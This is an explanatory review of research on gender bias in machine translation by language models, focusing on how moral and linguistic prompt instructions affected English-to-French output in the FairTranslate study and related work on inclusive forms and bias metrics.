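# Prompting Language Models to Reduce Gender Bias in Translation: Moral and Linguistic Instructions

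## Why do translation models get gender wrong, and what could an instruction change?

Gender bias in machine translation is a systematic skew in the gender that translation software assigns to people. It appears mostly where the source language leaves a person's gender unmarked and the target language marks it. For example, the software translates an English "doctor" into French as a man and a "nurse" as a woman, sometimes against clear evidence in the sentence. In *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) review over 100 studies and argue that the problem has no simple technical solution.

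Unlike older translation software, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take instructions in ordinary words. A user can ask for a translation without gender bias, name the word forms to use, or have the model work out who a pronoun refers to before it translates. Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025), in *FairTranslate*, compared several such instructions for translating English into French. What an instruction can do depends on which mistake the model makes, which in turn depends on grammar.

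### Gender in English and French

Every French noun has a grammatical gender, and its articles, adjectives, pronouns and many participles agree with it. When the noun refers to a person, its gender usually matches the person's. For example, a male nurse is an "infirmier" and a female nurse is an "infirmière". In English, most occupation nouns have one form for everybody, articles and adjectives do not change with gender, and gender shows mainly in "he", "she", "his" and "her".

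Possessives add a complication. English "his" and "her" follow the owner, while French possessives agree with the thing owned, so "son chien" can be his dog or her dog. The effect is easy to see in a sentence from the FairTranslate dataset, which exists in three versions (the changing words are in bold):

| Person | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Man | This dietitian is known for … needs of **his** patients | **Ce diététicien** est **reconnu** pour … de ses patients |
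| Woman | This dietitian is known for … needs of **her** patients | **Cette diététicienne** est **reconnue** pour … de ses patients |
| Inclusive | This dietitian is known for … needs of **their** patients | **Ce.tte diététicien.ne** est **reconnu.e** pour … de ses patients |

One word changes in the English, but three change in the French (the determiner, the noun and the participle), and none of them translates the English word. "Ses" stays the same because it agrees with "patients". So the first word of the French sentence depends on a clue near the end of the English one. To choose that word, a translator must link "his" to "dietitian", its antecedent (the noun it refers to). Linguists call this link coreference.

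The dotted spellings in the last row are inclusive forms, which join the masculine and feminine endings. French has no settled standard for them. Writers use "enseignant.e", "enseignant/e" and "enseignant-e" for a teacher, and the pronoun may be "iel", a blend of "il" (he) and "elle" (she), or "al" or "ul". Jourdan and colleagues picked one set and published a dictionary of alternatives so that a scorer can accept other recognised forms. A gender-neutral translation avoids new spellings by using standard vocabulary that does not mark anyone's gender. Vanmassenhove (2024), in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*, gives the example of "le personnel enseignant" (the teaching staff).

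### Three tasks that look alike

Discussions of "translating without bias" often run together three tasks with different standards of success.

The most tractable problem is using a gender clue that the source contains. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the pronoun "her" refers to the doctor, so a correct Spanish translation has "la doctora". A system that writes "el doctor" and "la enfermera" has changed the meaning. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, built the standard test of this ability, WinoMT. It has 3,888 English sentences, each with two people identified by occupation and a pronoun that refers to one of them. Software aligns each translation with its source, identifies the grammatical gender of the occupation of the person the pronoun refers to, and compares it with the pronoun's gender. Gender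 accuracy is the share of translated person terms whose gender matches the clue. People agree about 95% of the time on whom the pronoun in such sentences refers to, so there is usually a clear right answer.

Some source sentences are ambiguous, meaning they contain no clue to a person's gender. FairTranslate includes a sentence about "an engineer" at an industrial site and pairs it with three French versions, "un ingénieur", "une ingénieure" and "un.e ingénieur.e". All three are acceptable, so gender accuracy can't be measured on this sentence. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), in *ConGA*, therefore annotate errors and biases separately. They count an error when the translation contradicts a clue, and a bias when it adds a gender to an ambiguous person. They treat the second case differently because each sentence is acceptable on its own, and the problem is visible only when the translations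 favour one gender over many sentences.

*Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of gender bias that takes the share of masculine translations for an occupation, subtracts a reference share, and divides by that reference. Suppose a system translates 85% of ambiguous mentions of engineers as masculine. Against a reference of equal shares, it scores (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.7, a strong masculine bias. Against a workforce in which 85% of engineers are men, it scores zero. Choosing between these references is a moral decision that no experiment can settle. A gender-neutral translation avoids that choice, and it is the only kind of success a reader can recognise in a single sentence. When Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues ran ambiguous English texts through several systems into French and Greek, the output preserved the ambiguity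 in fewer than 15% of instances on average.

Translating singular "they" into French takes two steps. The model has to treat "they" as one person, then refer to that person without the French for "he" or "she". A translation that uses "ils", the masculine plural, fails at the first step. One that uses "il" ("he") fails at the second. Jourdan and colleagues count a translation as successful if it uses "iel" or avoids a pronoun. They acknowledge that "they" could be plural in a few of their English sentences.

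Studies draw the line between an ambiguous source and singular "they" in different places, so their results are easy to misread. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, made a version of WinoMT without gender clues by replacing "he" and "she" with "they". There, "they" means that the gender is unknown, and a masculine translation is only evidence of the model's habits. In FairTranslate, "their patients" is itself the clue, so the expected output is the inclusive form and translating "dietitian" as masculine counts as wrong. Neither convention is mistaken, because English uses the same word for a person whose gender is unstated and for a person who is non-binary.

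### The masculine default and the stereotype

Most gender errors in translation come from two tendencies. With the masculine default, the model uses the masculine form when the source does not call for it, whatever the occupation. With occupational stereotyping, the model chooses the gender according to the job, so it translates engineers as men and housekeepers as women.

Manna and colleagues give two Italian translations that ChatGPT produced in September 2025. It translated a housekeeper referred to as "he" in English with the feminine "la governante", and a farmer referred to as "she" with the masculine "il contadino". Only stereotyping can explain the first error, since a masculine default would have given the correct gender. Either stereotyping or a masculine default could explain the second, since both would produce a masculine noun.

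A larger test can separate the effect of stereotypes from that of the masculine default. The same study ran WinoMT through the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. When the pronoun was "she" and the occupation was stereotypically female, the model produced the feminine form in 39.5% of sentences. When the occupation was stereotypically male, the figure fell to 9.9%, a drop caused by the stereotype. But 39.5% is very low for sentences in which the pronoun and the stereotype both point to a woman, and the masculine default must explain most of those errors. With "he", accuracy was 90.2% where the stereotype agreed and 70.2% where it did not. In the sentences with no gender clue, 85.3% of the forms with a detectable gender were masculine.

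A model that ignores pronouns can thus still score high accuracy on "he". To check for this, Manna and colleagues paired sentences that differ only in "he" or "she" and gave credit only when the model got both right. Llama 2 did so for 13.1% of pairs.

Translation models learn both habits from human-written text, in which Vanmassenhove distinguishes two faults. The first is that men and masculine words appear more often, which contributes to the masculine default. In Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings that is a common source of training data, male speakers outnumber female speakers two to one. *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (2023), which counted gendered words across 55 languages, found more masculine than feminine representation on average in all three of its datasets, although the balance varied considerably with the kind of text. The second fault is that the text associates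 jobs with genders. Models learn these associations along with the vocabulary, which contributes to stereotyping.

French grammar makes the coverage problem worse. The masculine is traditionally also the generic, or unmarked, form, so masculine occupation nouns appear in French text even when they don't refer to a particular man. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), a study of Basque, found that translations from Basque into gendered languages reflected real differences between occupations to a limited extent and exaggerated the masculine default. It attributes this default to masculine forms being both frequent and unmarked.

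A translation model that outputs the most likely form is likely to exaggerate any gender imbalance in its training data. If 70% of the relevant examples are masculine, a system that always picks the more likely option will write the masculine every time. Vanmassenhove describes an experiment in which researchers trained models and then had them translate their own training data. The masculine singular "président", already the most common form of the word, became even more common, while the feminine plural "présidentes" became rarer and disappeared from the output of some models.

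A model's choice of gender depends on more than how often each form of a word appears in its training data. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that translate speech, where the speaker's voice offers a clue that text lacks. For the French terms it examined, the masculine made up about 71% of occurrences in the training data on average. Yet when the main model wrote a feminine form, that form was the rarer one for that word in 130 of 152 cases. The model had learned a general tendency towards the masculine, which evidence from the voice could override. These were small systems trained on one collection of talks, so the result may not carry over to large language models. If it does, an instruction in the prompt might also shift the tendency.

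### What a prompt can change

A prompt is the text a user gives a language model. For translation, it contains the request and the sentence to translate. Conventional neural translation systems cannot take such a request, as Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024) point out in *The power of Prompts*.

The model then writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given all the text so far, including the prompt. Training has fixed the numbers the model uses to turn text into probabilities, so a prompt changes only the text that goes in. With a sentence about a female dietitian, a model might give "Ce" a probability of 0.8 and "Cette" 0.2 (invented figures). If an added instruction moves them to 0.6 and 0.4, and the software always takes the likeliest piece, the translation stays the same. It changes only if the instruction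 makes "Cette" more likely than "Ce". A form such as "ce.tte", which hardly occurs in ordinary French text, starts with a much lower probability than "cette".

Some evidence suggests that models hold more information about gender than their translations show. Manna and colleagues compared Llama 2 with two models built from it, one trained further on translation data and the other also trained to follow translation instructions. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier word while it writes the next. In one part of the network, attention to the feminine pronoun rose from 0.11 to 0.17 after the translation training, but gender accuracy did not improve (48.9% before, 47.4% after). Only the instruction-trained version did better, at 58.6%. That gain came from retraining rather than prompting, and attention weights are correlational evidence, as Manna and colleagues acknowledge.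 But if a model registers the pronoun without using it in the translation, a well-chosen prompt might lead the model to use it.

Jourdan and colleagues compare a baseline prompt, a plain request to translate, with prompts that put one of three kinds of instruction in front of it. The moral instruction, taken from earlier work on English-to-Chinese translation, reads, "You are a translation model without gender bias and LGBTQA+ friendly." It states an aim but doesn't specify which words to use. The linguistic instruction lists French neutral forms, among them "iel", "lea" and "ce·tte", and restricts them to cases where someone explicitly requests them. They also had to tell the model to use the ordinary masculine or feminine otherwise, because mentioning neutral forms led models to use them in every sentence. The third instruction combines the other two. What counts as an explicit request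 seems unclear, since the only candidate in the prompt is the word "they" or "their" in the English sentence.

Other prompts are meant to help the model use clues about a person's gender. Sant and colleagues gave the model five English sentences with translations to imitate. In one version, they invented these examples so that women and unstereotypical roles appeared often. Another version explained the problem of gender bias and stated the goal of reducing it. A third kind had the model reason step by step, finding the pronoun, deciding which person it refers to, and settling that person's gender before translating.

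The most direct method is to state the gender outright, and it is older than prompting. In 2018 Vanmassenhove and colleagues tagged each source sentence with the speaker's gender. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations* (2020) tagged individual source words, using coreference resolution software to supply the tags for WinoMT. Stanovsky and colleagues tried a cruder version, putting "handsome" before male characters and "pretty" before female ones, and Google Translate's gender accuracy in Spanish rose from 53.1% to 63.5%. They call this impractical as a general remedy because someone must already have worked out who the pronoun refers to. A prompt stating that the dietitian is a woman has the same limitation. If the source is ambiguous, such a prompt can help only when the user knows the gender from outside the text.

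### How researchers score the result

Gender accuracy alone does not reveal which habit is at fault, so studies add two gaps. Both usually rest on the F1 score, which combines two proportions. For the masculine, precision is the share of masculine translations that should have been masculine, and recall is the share of men in the source who came out masculine. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

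The first gap, ΔG, is the F1 score for masculine terms minus the F1 score for feminine terms. The second, ΔS, is the score on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes minus the score on sentences that go against them. Stanovsky and colleagues compute ΔS from F1 scores, whereas *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations* defines it as a difference in accuracy, so the values are not always comparable between papers. The ideal value for both gaps is zero. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) stresses that a large negative value is as undesirable as a large positive one, because it means that the bias has reversed.

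Three imaginary models show why the gaps are needed. Take a test with as many women as men, in which half the occupations are stereotypically male and half female:

| Behaviour of the model | Gender accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a gender at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always writes the masculine | 50% | 67 | 0 |
| Always follows the stereotype | 50% | 0 | 100 |

All three have the same accuracy, but the masculine default shows up only in ΔG and stereotyping only in ΔS. Real models combine both patterns, and a prompt may reduce one gap without changing the other.

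None of these numbers measures general translation quality, so researchers also use BLEU and COMET. BLEU counts the words and word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference, while COMET is a neural network trained on human judgements to score how well a translation conveys the meaning. BLEU treats "chirurgien" and "chirurgienne" (a male and a female surgeon) as unrelated words, so a wrong gender lowers the score directly. Such differences affect COMET less. WinoMT has no reference translations, which BLEU requires, so studies that rely on it have to measure general quality on a second set of sentences. FairTranslate supplies a French reference for every English sentence and gender.

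## What happens when a model is told to be unbiased, to use inclusive forms, or both?

The idea of correcting a language model's bias with a sentence of moral advice is older than ChatGPT. Researchers first tried it on programs that answer questions about a short text, then on translation into Chinese. FairTranslate took its moral instruction from the translation experiment.

### Moral advice before FairTranslate

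In *Ethical-Advice Taker*, Zhao, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) asked models questions that have no right answer. In one, an atheist man gets off a flight to visit a Buddhist man, and the question is who sneaked across the border illegally. Nothing in the text indicates which man did it, so a steady preference for one of them reflects a stereotype. Zhao and colleagues then added a sentence of advice, such as that judging whether someone is a criminal by their religion is discrimination, and checked whether the preference went away.

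They wrote 312 such sentences about religion, ethnicity and gender. Some of the advice deliberately endorsed the prejudice, so a model that understood it should have become more biased. In other cases the advice was sound but off topic, such as a remark about gender beside a question about religion, and should have changed nothing. Without these controls, a model could pass the test by answering evenly whenever it was given any advice.

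The main model was RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with extra training in reading comprehension. The ethical advice did not reduce its bias, and the controls failed too. Larger models built on T5, another language model, did not respond either, and they tended to be more biased than the small ones. After further training on a few thousand examples about religion, RoBERTa followed advice in new questions about religion and, to some extent, ethnicity, but almost none of this carried over to gender. None of these models had the general instruction training that chat models receive, so the result is a starting point and only weak evidence about current systems.

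Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Binary Gender*, applied the idea to English-to-Chinese translation. They reasoned that a biased model might lack moral context or knowledge of certain identities, so they wrote a prompt addition to supply each. For the moral addition, they cite Zhao and colleagues as proposing that models can understand moral advice. That is a generous reading, since the models in that study did so only after further training.

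Chen and colleagues' dataset has 3,116 English sentences that describe a person with a word such as "cunning", whose tone depends on the context. Each sentence has 14 versions, which differ in the person described: a "person", a man, a woman, or someone with one of eleven other identities, among them transgender, genderqueer, lesbian and gay. The grammar of the Chinese sentence does not have to change with the identity, so they looked for bias in the quality and tone of the translation. For example, one model translated "gruff" with a word for a hoarse voice when the reply came from a man, and with a word for brutishness when it came from a transgender person.

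The moral addition was almost word for word the sentence that FairTranslate later used. The other addition was a glossary that gave the Chinese term for each of the eleven identities. Chen and colleagues compared the additions on the 538 sentences that they had adapted from dictionary examples:

| Prompt | COMET score, average of three models | Negative shift in tone, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) |
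|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.31 | 5.03 |
| Moral | 75.06 | 6.49 |
| Glossary | 79.13 | −0.34 |
| Moral and glossary | 79.30 | −0.74 |

The last column is the sum of two differences, in percentage points, where zero means equal treatment. The first is how much more often a positive word turned negative for the eleven identities than for men and women, and the second is how much less often a negative word turned positive.

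The glossary leads in COMET partly because it contains part of the answer, whereas with the plain request the models often left out the identity word. Chen and colleagues concede that this comparison is not strictly fair, but they consider the comparison of tone fair. The moral sentence, which told the model to be LGBTQA+ friendly, made the translations more positive for everybody but widened the gap in tone between groups. The average tone score rose from 0.25 to 0.32 for men and women and only from 0.16 to 0.19 for the other identities. This result comes from a single small model, so it shows only that a moral instruction can backfire.

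Translating into Chinese with a glossary is also easier for the model than using inclusive forms in French, because the English sentence contains the word "genderqueer" and the prompt gives its Chinese equivalent. In French, the model must first determine whether the sentence calls for an inclusive form.

### The FairTranslate experiment

Jourdan and colleagues built their dataset around 62 occupations. Belgian employment statistics show 22 of them to be held mostly by men and 22 mostly by women, while the remaining 18, among them lawyer, teacher and accountant, are fairly balanced. Each occupation has 13 base sentences:

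| Type of sentence | Per occupation | Total | Clue to the person's gender in English | Average length in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 5 | 310 | None | 14 words |
| Unambiguous | 5 | 310 | A pronoun or other clue near the occupation | 19 words |
| Long unambiguous | 3 | 186 | A clue as far from the occupation as possible | 40 words |

That makes 806 base sentences, each with a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive version, for a total of 2,418 pairs of English and French sentences.

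The team worked backwards, from French to English, to cover the ways French marks gender. A person prompted two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, to draft the French sentences, then reviewed the drafts and edited them where necessary. The team then produced the three versions of each sentence by changing only the occupation and the words that agree with it. In the English translations, the versions differ only in words such as "he", "she" and "they", and a human reviewer checked that nothing else had changed.

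The ambiguous sentences have nothing to change, so their English is identical in all three versions. The model translates the same sentence three times, and the scorer compares the output with a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive reference in turn, so no single translation can match all three.

Jourdan and colleagues tested four models whose weights anyone can download: Gemma2-2B from Google, Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral AI, and Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.3-70B from Meta. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. All four date from 2023 or 2024. They received no extra training and no sample translations, only one of these prompts:

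| Prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Baseline | "Translate the following sentences from English to French", then the sentence, then "Respond with the translation only, nothing else." |
| Moral | "You are a translation model without gender bias and LGBTQA+ friendly." Then the baseline prompt. |
| Linguistic | A list of forms ("iel", "un·e", "lea", "ce·tte", "étudiant·e") "to be applied only if explicitly requested". "Otherwise, use the classic feminine or masculine form." Then the baseline prompt. |
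| Combined | The moral instruction, the linguistic instruction and the baseline prompt. |

The design follows the reasoning of Chen and colleagues. The moral instruction should help if the models lack a moral aim, and the linguistic instruction should help if they lack knowledge of the French forms.

### How often the models used inclusive forms

Jourdan and colleagues counted how many French translations of the 806 inclusive versions contained a recognised inclusive form. The last two columns below, calculated from their counts, compare the combined instruction's gain over the baseline with the sum of the separate gains over the baseline from the moral and linguistic instructions.

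| Model | Baseline | Moral | Linguistic | Combined | Separate gains added | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 5 | 9 | 29 | 49 | 28 | 44 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 10 | 42 | 12 | 41 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 0 | 19 | 12 | 86 | 31 | 86 |

The combined instruction gave the highest count in every model. In three of the four models, its gain was clearly larger than the gains from the two separate instructions combined. Mistral-7B's count hardly changed under any of the instructions.

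At best, 86 of the 806 sentences (10.7%) counted as inclusive. The standard was lenient, since one inclusive form was enough even if the rest of the sentence was masculine. Occupation nouns in particular stayed overwhelmingly masculine. But the count may have missed some forms, because the published list of spellings uses full stops ("un.e") where the prompt uses raised dots ("un·e").

The 10.7% figure also needs correcting for ambiguous sentences. Of the 806 inclusive versions, 310 have an English source with no clue to the person's gender, so an ordinary masculine or feminine translation is not a mistake. The fair denominator is the other 496, which should be translated with an inclusive form because of a clue such as "they" or "their". The published counts do not separate the two groups. If all 86 of Llama3.3-70B's successes were among the 496, its rate would be 17.3%, the highest possible.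 If they were spread evenly over all 806, it would still be 10.7%. Either way, at least 410 of the 496 sentences with a clue were translated without any recognised inclusive form.

Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Gemma2-2B went from 5 sentences to 9 with the moral instruction, and Llama3.3-70B did slightly better with the moral instruction than with the linguistic one (19 against 12). Jourdan and colleagues ran significance tests on the quality scores but report none for these counts, and gaps of four or seven sentences in 806 are too small to support a conclusion. The jump from 12 or 19 to 86 is much less likely to be due to chance.

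Model size doesn't explain the pattern well. The largest model has the highest count, but the smallest, Gemma2-2B, comes second, ahead of models three and four times its size. Gemma2-2B was also the only model to use inclusive forms in more than one sentence without any instruction.

The most informative result may be that Llama3.3-70B used inclusive French forms in 19 sentences under the moral instruction. That prompt names no French forms, so the model must have learned some in training. Yet with the plain request it used none in 806 translations. An English "their" alone did not prompt it to use them. A lack of training on these forms therefore can't fully explain their absence, at least for this model.

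### The wording of the linguistic instruction

The linguistic instruction is closer to a restriction on inclusive French than a request for it, since it allows the forms "only if explicitly requested". The nearest thing to a request is a "they" or "their" in the English sentence, but an English pronoun doesn't specify a particular spelling in French. A careful human translator could reasonably follow the instruction without using any inclusive forms, putting every sentence into the masculine or feminine, including those about a person called "they".

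Jourdan and colleagues presumably meant the English pronoun to count as the request, since they treated it as one in their scoring. But they did not explain this in the prompt, so the linguistic counts of 29, 1, 10 and 12 reflect both whether each model can use the forms and how it interpreted an unclear condition.

The team added the sentence about classic forms only because the models were otherwise neutralising everything, though they give no figures for the earlier wording. That behaviour is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the low counts underscore the models' inability to integrate recent French usage. Models that neutralise every sentence when the prompt merely mentions inclusive forms can evidently write them, but they could not tell which sentences called for them.

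Without the added sentence, the models used inclusive forms even for a dietitian with "his patients", but with it they mostly used the masculine for a dietitian with "their patients". An instruction might avoid both errors by asking for inclusive forms when "they" or "their" refers to one person, and for the masculine or feminine when the sentence has "he" or "she". None of the four prompts contains such a rule, so FairTranslate doesn't show how well the models would follow one.

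Even that rule would require the model to recognise a singular "they", which models often mistake for a plural, especially when the pronoun is far from the word for the occupation. Better wording would make the user's request clear, but it would not make it easier to work out whom "they" refers to.

### Does the moral sentence supply the missing request?

The linguistic instruction reserves inclusive forms for when someone asks for them. One explanation for the strong combined effect is that the phrase "LGBTQA+ friendly" in the moral instruction serves as that request. This is an inference from the counts, and Jourdan and colleagues did not test it.

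Several results fit this explanation. Adding the moral sentence to the linguistic instruction raised the number of sentences with inclusive forms from 12 to 86 in Llama3.3-70B and from 10 to 42 in Llama3.1-8B, while the moral sentence alone added only 19 and 3. The effect was weaker in Gemma2-2B, which rose from 29 to 49. Gemma2-2B had used inclusive forms more often than the Llama models under the linguistic instruction alone, as one might expect if the condition affected it less. The pronouns in Llama3.3-70B's translations also fit, since the combined instruction produced "iel" more often where "they" was close to the occupation but made no difference where it was far away. Distance should have mattered less if the model had treated the moral sentence as a request to neutralise everything.

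A simpler explanation is also possible. A model's output changes only when a new form becomes more likely than the old one, so two instructions can change it together even if neither is strong enough alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that the odds of "ce.tte" against "ce" are 1 to 30 and that each instruction multiplies them by six. Either instruction alone raises the odds to 1 to 5, so the model still writes "ce". Both together raise them to 36 to 30, so the model writes "ce.tte". This explanation would hold even if the moral sentence did not act as a request and the two instructions were unrelated.

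If each instruction multiplies the odds, the combined count should be close to the product of the separate effects, not their sum. Two models allow a rough check. For Gemma2-2B, the moral instruction multiplied the baseline count by 1.8 and the linguistic instruction multiplied it by 5.8, which predicts about 52 sentences with both. The model produced 49. For Llama3.1-8B, the factors are 4 and 10, which predicts 40, and the model produced 42. The agreement may be luck, because the baselines are only 5 sentences and 1 sentence. The calculation is impossible for Mistral-7B and Llama3.3-70B, whose baselines are zero. In the two models that can be checked, though, the combined effect is no larger than expected from two independent effects, so the fact that it exceeds the sum is weak evidence that the moral sentence acts as a request.

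A few more prompts could distinguish between the explanations. If the moral sentence works as a request, replacing it with a plain sentence such as "Inclusive forms are requested" should do at least as well. The moral sentence should also add much less when the list of forms has no condition attached. Testing "without gender bias" and "LGBTQA+ friendly" separately would also help, because they are different aims. A translator could meet the first by using the masculine and the feminine equally often, without writing "iel".

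FairTranslate also lacks controls like those in Zhao and colleagues' study. Testing a prompt that mentioned LGBTQA+ people with no moral aim, or with the opposite one, would show whether the models respond to the meaning of the advice or only to vocabulary that often appears near inclusive French in their training text. The second is plausible, because merely mentioning neutral forms made the models use them everywhere. There is also little evidence that moral content alone reduces gender bias in translation. Sant and colleagues had no success with a prompt that explained the problem to the model.

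### Asking for the forms outright

*Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) studied new Italian word endings that replace the masculine "-o" and the feminine "-a". One of them is an asterisk, which makes the word for a friend of any gender "amic\*". The prompt asked for a translation with the asterisk in place of masculine and feminine endings in words that refer to people. It could request this without conditions because none of the 841 English test sentences reveals anyone's gender.

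The four models differed widely in how often they used the asterisk correctly. Among the gendered words that could be matched with the reference, GPT-4 did so in 74.63% of cases and Mixtral, a larger model from Mistral AI, in 37.92%. The rate was 0.57% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 0% for Tower, a model specialised in translation. Tower's translations were otherwise fluent, but it kept using ordinary masculine and feminine Italian forms.

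The 74.63% somewhat overstates GPT-4's performance, because only 57% of the expected words could be matched. GPT-4 got 42.6% of all expected words right. That is still far above any result in FairTranslate, although FairTranslate counts sentences rather than words and covers different models and languages. The result shows at least that a capable model of early 2024 could write many unfamiliar inclusive forms when the user plainly asked for them.

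GPT-4 and Mixtral also overused the new endings, and Piergentili and colleagues found that most of those the two models produced were in the wrong place. In a related test with another symbol, the schwa ("ə"), Mixtral changed "silenzio" (silence) to "silenziə". The prompt had limited the new endings to words for human beings, but the models did not keep to that limit. Similarly, mentioning neutral forms in the French prompt led to their use in sentences that did not need them.

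Adding sample translations to the prompt raised the share of correct words from 42.6% to 55.9% for GPT-4 with eight samples, and from 13.4% to 49.0% for Mixtral with four. Each sample paired the inclusive translation with an ordinary gendered one (or, for Mixtral, with both a masculine and a feminine one) to show which words should change. But GPT-4 still misplaced about as many endings as before, and Mixtral misplaced considerably more.

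Detailed rules are another possible remedy, but a more recent Polish study gives little reason to expect them to help small open models much. In *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, Wróblewska and Żuk (2025) wrote long guidelines that told the model to act as an editor. The guidelines listed Polish expressions that leave women out, gave suitable alternatives for each kind of text, and explained the rules of agreement. Inclusive Polish here means naming women alongside men rather than avoiding gender.

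The main task was to rewrite ordinary Polish text inclusively. Bielik-11B, a Polish model, scored an F1 of 0.42 out of 100 without the guidelines and 2.86 with the better of two versions of them. In the second case, its recall was 13.62% and its precision 1.60%, meaning that it made about one in seven of the necessary changes, along with many more that nobody had asked for. Further training on thousands of human-edited examples raised the F1 score to 59.85 without the guidelines. Versions of the model trained and tested with the guidelines scored 51.94 or less.

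When the untrained model translated from English into Polish, the effect of the guidelines depended on the language of the user's request. With a request in English, the Polish version of the guidelines raised the BLEU score from 27.39 to 32.31. With a request in Polish, it lowered the score from 41.49 to 35.80. Wróblewska and Żuk conclude that such guidelines significantly improve translation into Polish. This is true of three of their four comparisons with sample translations in the prompt, but not of the case above where the request was in Polish. The reference translations used inclusive Polish, but BLEU counts every matching word alike, so a higher score might come from better wording elsewhere in the sentence rather than from more feminine nouns.

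## Do the instructions change the gender of occupation terms?

FairTranslate counts a translation as inclusive if it has at least one inclusive word, so a translation with "iel" is counted even if the job title is the masculine "un ingénieur". The count covers only the inclusive versions of the sentences, so it leaves out women's job titles, which need no new spelling in French. Jourdan and colleagues therefore looked at the occupation nouns separately, in the masculine, feminine and inclusive versions of each sentence.

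### Reading gender from the noun

They first kept only the sentences in which the model had translated the occupation correctly. If it had translated "nurse" as "chirurgien" (surgeon), for example, they dropped the sentence. A program then looked up the noun in a list of each occupation's masculine, feminine and inclusive forms and compared its gender with the sentence's label. For a female nurse, the matching form was "infirmière".

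This filter can also remove good translations. A neutral rewording such as "le personnel soignant" (the nursing staff) matches none of the three listed forms, so the filter would drop it instead of counting it as a success. The filter may also leave a different set of sentences for each prompt, which could account for part of any change. Some nouns, such as "comptable" (accountant) and "journaliste" (journalist), have one form for men and women, so the program could not determine their gender without checking the article.

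The 310 ambiguous sentences complicate these results, as they do the inclusive counts, because Jourdan and colleagues don't mention treating them separately. If the 806 feminine versions include them, a model that followed every clue and used the masculine everywhere else would produce only 61.5% feminine nouns.

### What happened in each model

All four models used mostly masculine occupation nouns, whether the sentence was labelled masculine, feminine or inclusive, and the instructions did not change that. In Llama3.1-8B, the instructions slightly raised the share of women who received a feminine title and introduced a few inclusive nouns. Gemma2-2B behaved similarly. In Mistral-7B and Llama3.3-70B, the feminine share fell, and neither model produced any inclusive occupation nouns.

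Yet Llama3.3-70B used inclusive forms in 86 sentences under the combined instruction. Unless the filter hid some nouns, these must all have been pronouns or determiners, such as "iel" and "un.e", rather than occupation terms.

Jourdan and colleagues present these shares in charts, without significance tests. Their BLEU scores allow a rough check. The masculine and feminine references differ only in their gendered words, so the gap between the two scores depends largely on which gender the model writes. The table gives the BLEU score for male versions minus the score for female versions, calculated from their results:

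| Model | Baseline | Moral | Linguistic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 3.03 | 2.99 | 2.28 | 2.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.42 | 3.19 | 4.03 | 2.93 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.45 | 3.46 | 1.72 | 2.42 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 4.42 | 5.38 | 3.92 | 4.70 |

In Mistral-7B, the BLEU advantage of male over female versions grew under every instruction, which fits the model's loss of feminine nouns. The moral instruction widened this gap in three of the four models, while the linguistic instruction narrowed it in three. Averaged over the four models, the gap rose from 3.1 points to 3.2 under the combined instruction and to 3.8 under the moral one, although Jourdan and colleagues write that prompting reduced it. Many of these changes are smaller than a point and may be chance, but there is no sign that asking for fairness reliably helps women.

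### Why women's titles may gain nothing

None of the instructions calls for feminine titles. The linguistic instruction at least mentions the feminine in its closing line, which may be why it did better than the moral one on the BLEU gap.

The moral instruction asks for a translation "without gender bias". Because the masculine is traditionally the generic form in French, a model could treat "un ingénieur" as the unbiased choice. However, readers do not interpret the masculine as neutral. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) cites a 2008 experiment in which French and German speakers tended to picture men when they read masculine plural job titles, even for jobs associated with women.

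Doyen and Todirascu measured how often six language models use such masculine generics. They took everyday questions and requests in French, removed those that referred to particular people, and searched the answers for masculine nouns used for people of any gender. About 27.6% of answers contained one when the question did not, and about 78.6% when it did. The second figure is hard to interpret, because a question about students naturally calls for an answer about students. But the models rarely used inclusive or neutral wording on their own, so masculine generics are common in current French output. Doyen and Todirascu did not test translation or ask the models to be unbiased.

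Spelling may also contribute. A model writes from left to right, and "un·e ingénieur·e" starts with the same letters as "un ingénieur". An instruction might shift some probability from "une" to "un·e", which would make the model more likely to start with "un". If it then fails to add the dotted ending, the result is masculine. This would explain how feminine nouns could become rarer without inclusive nouns becoming more common, as in Mistral-7B and Llama3.3-70B. FairTranslate tests neither this conjecture nor the generic-masculine explanation.

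A more basic explanation is that the model ignores the pronoun, though researchers have tested this only with a plain request to translate. In Manna and colleagues' English-to-Italian experiment, Llama 2 chose the right gender for 80.8% of men and 23.3% of women. Its results on sentence pairs and on sentences with no clue to gender showed that it often ignored the pronoun and used the masculine by default. It never used the feminine for a mechanic, and 73.4% of the pairs it got right involved jobs associated with women.

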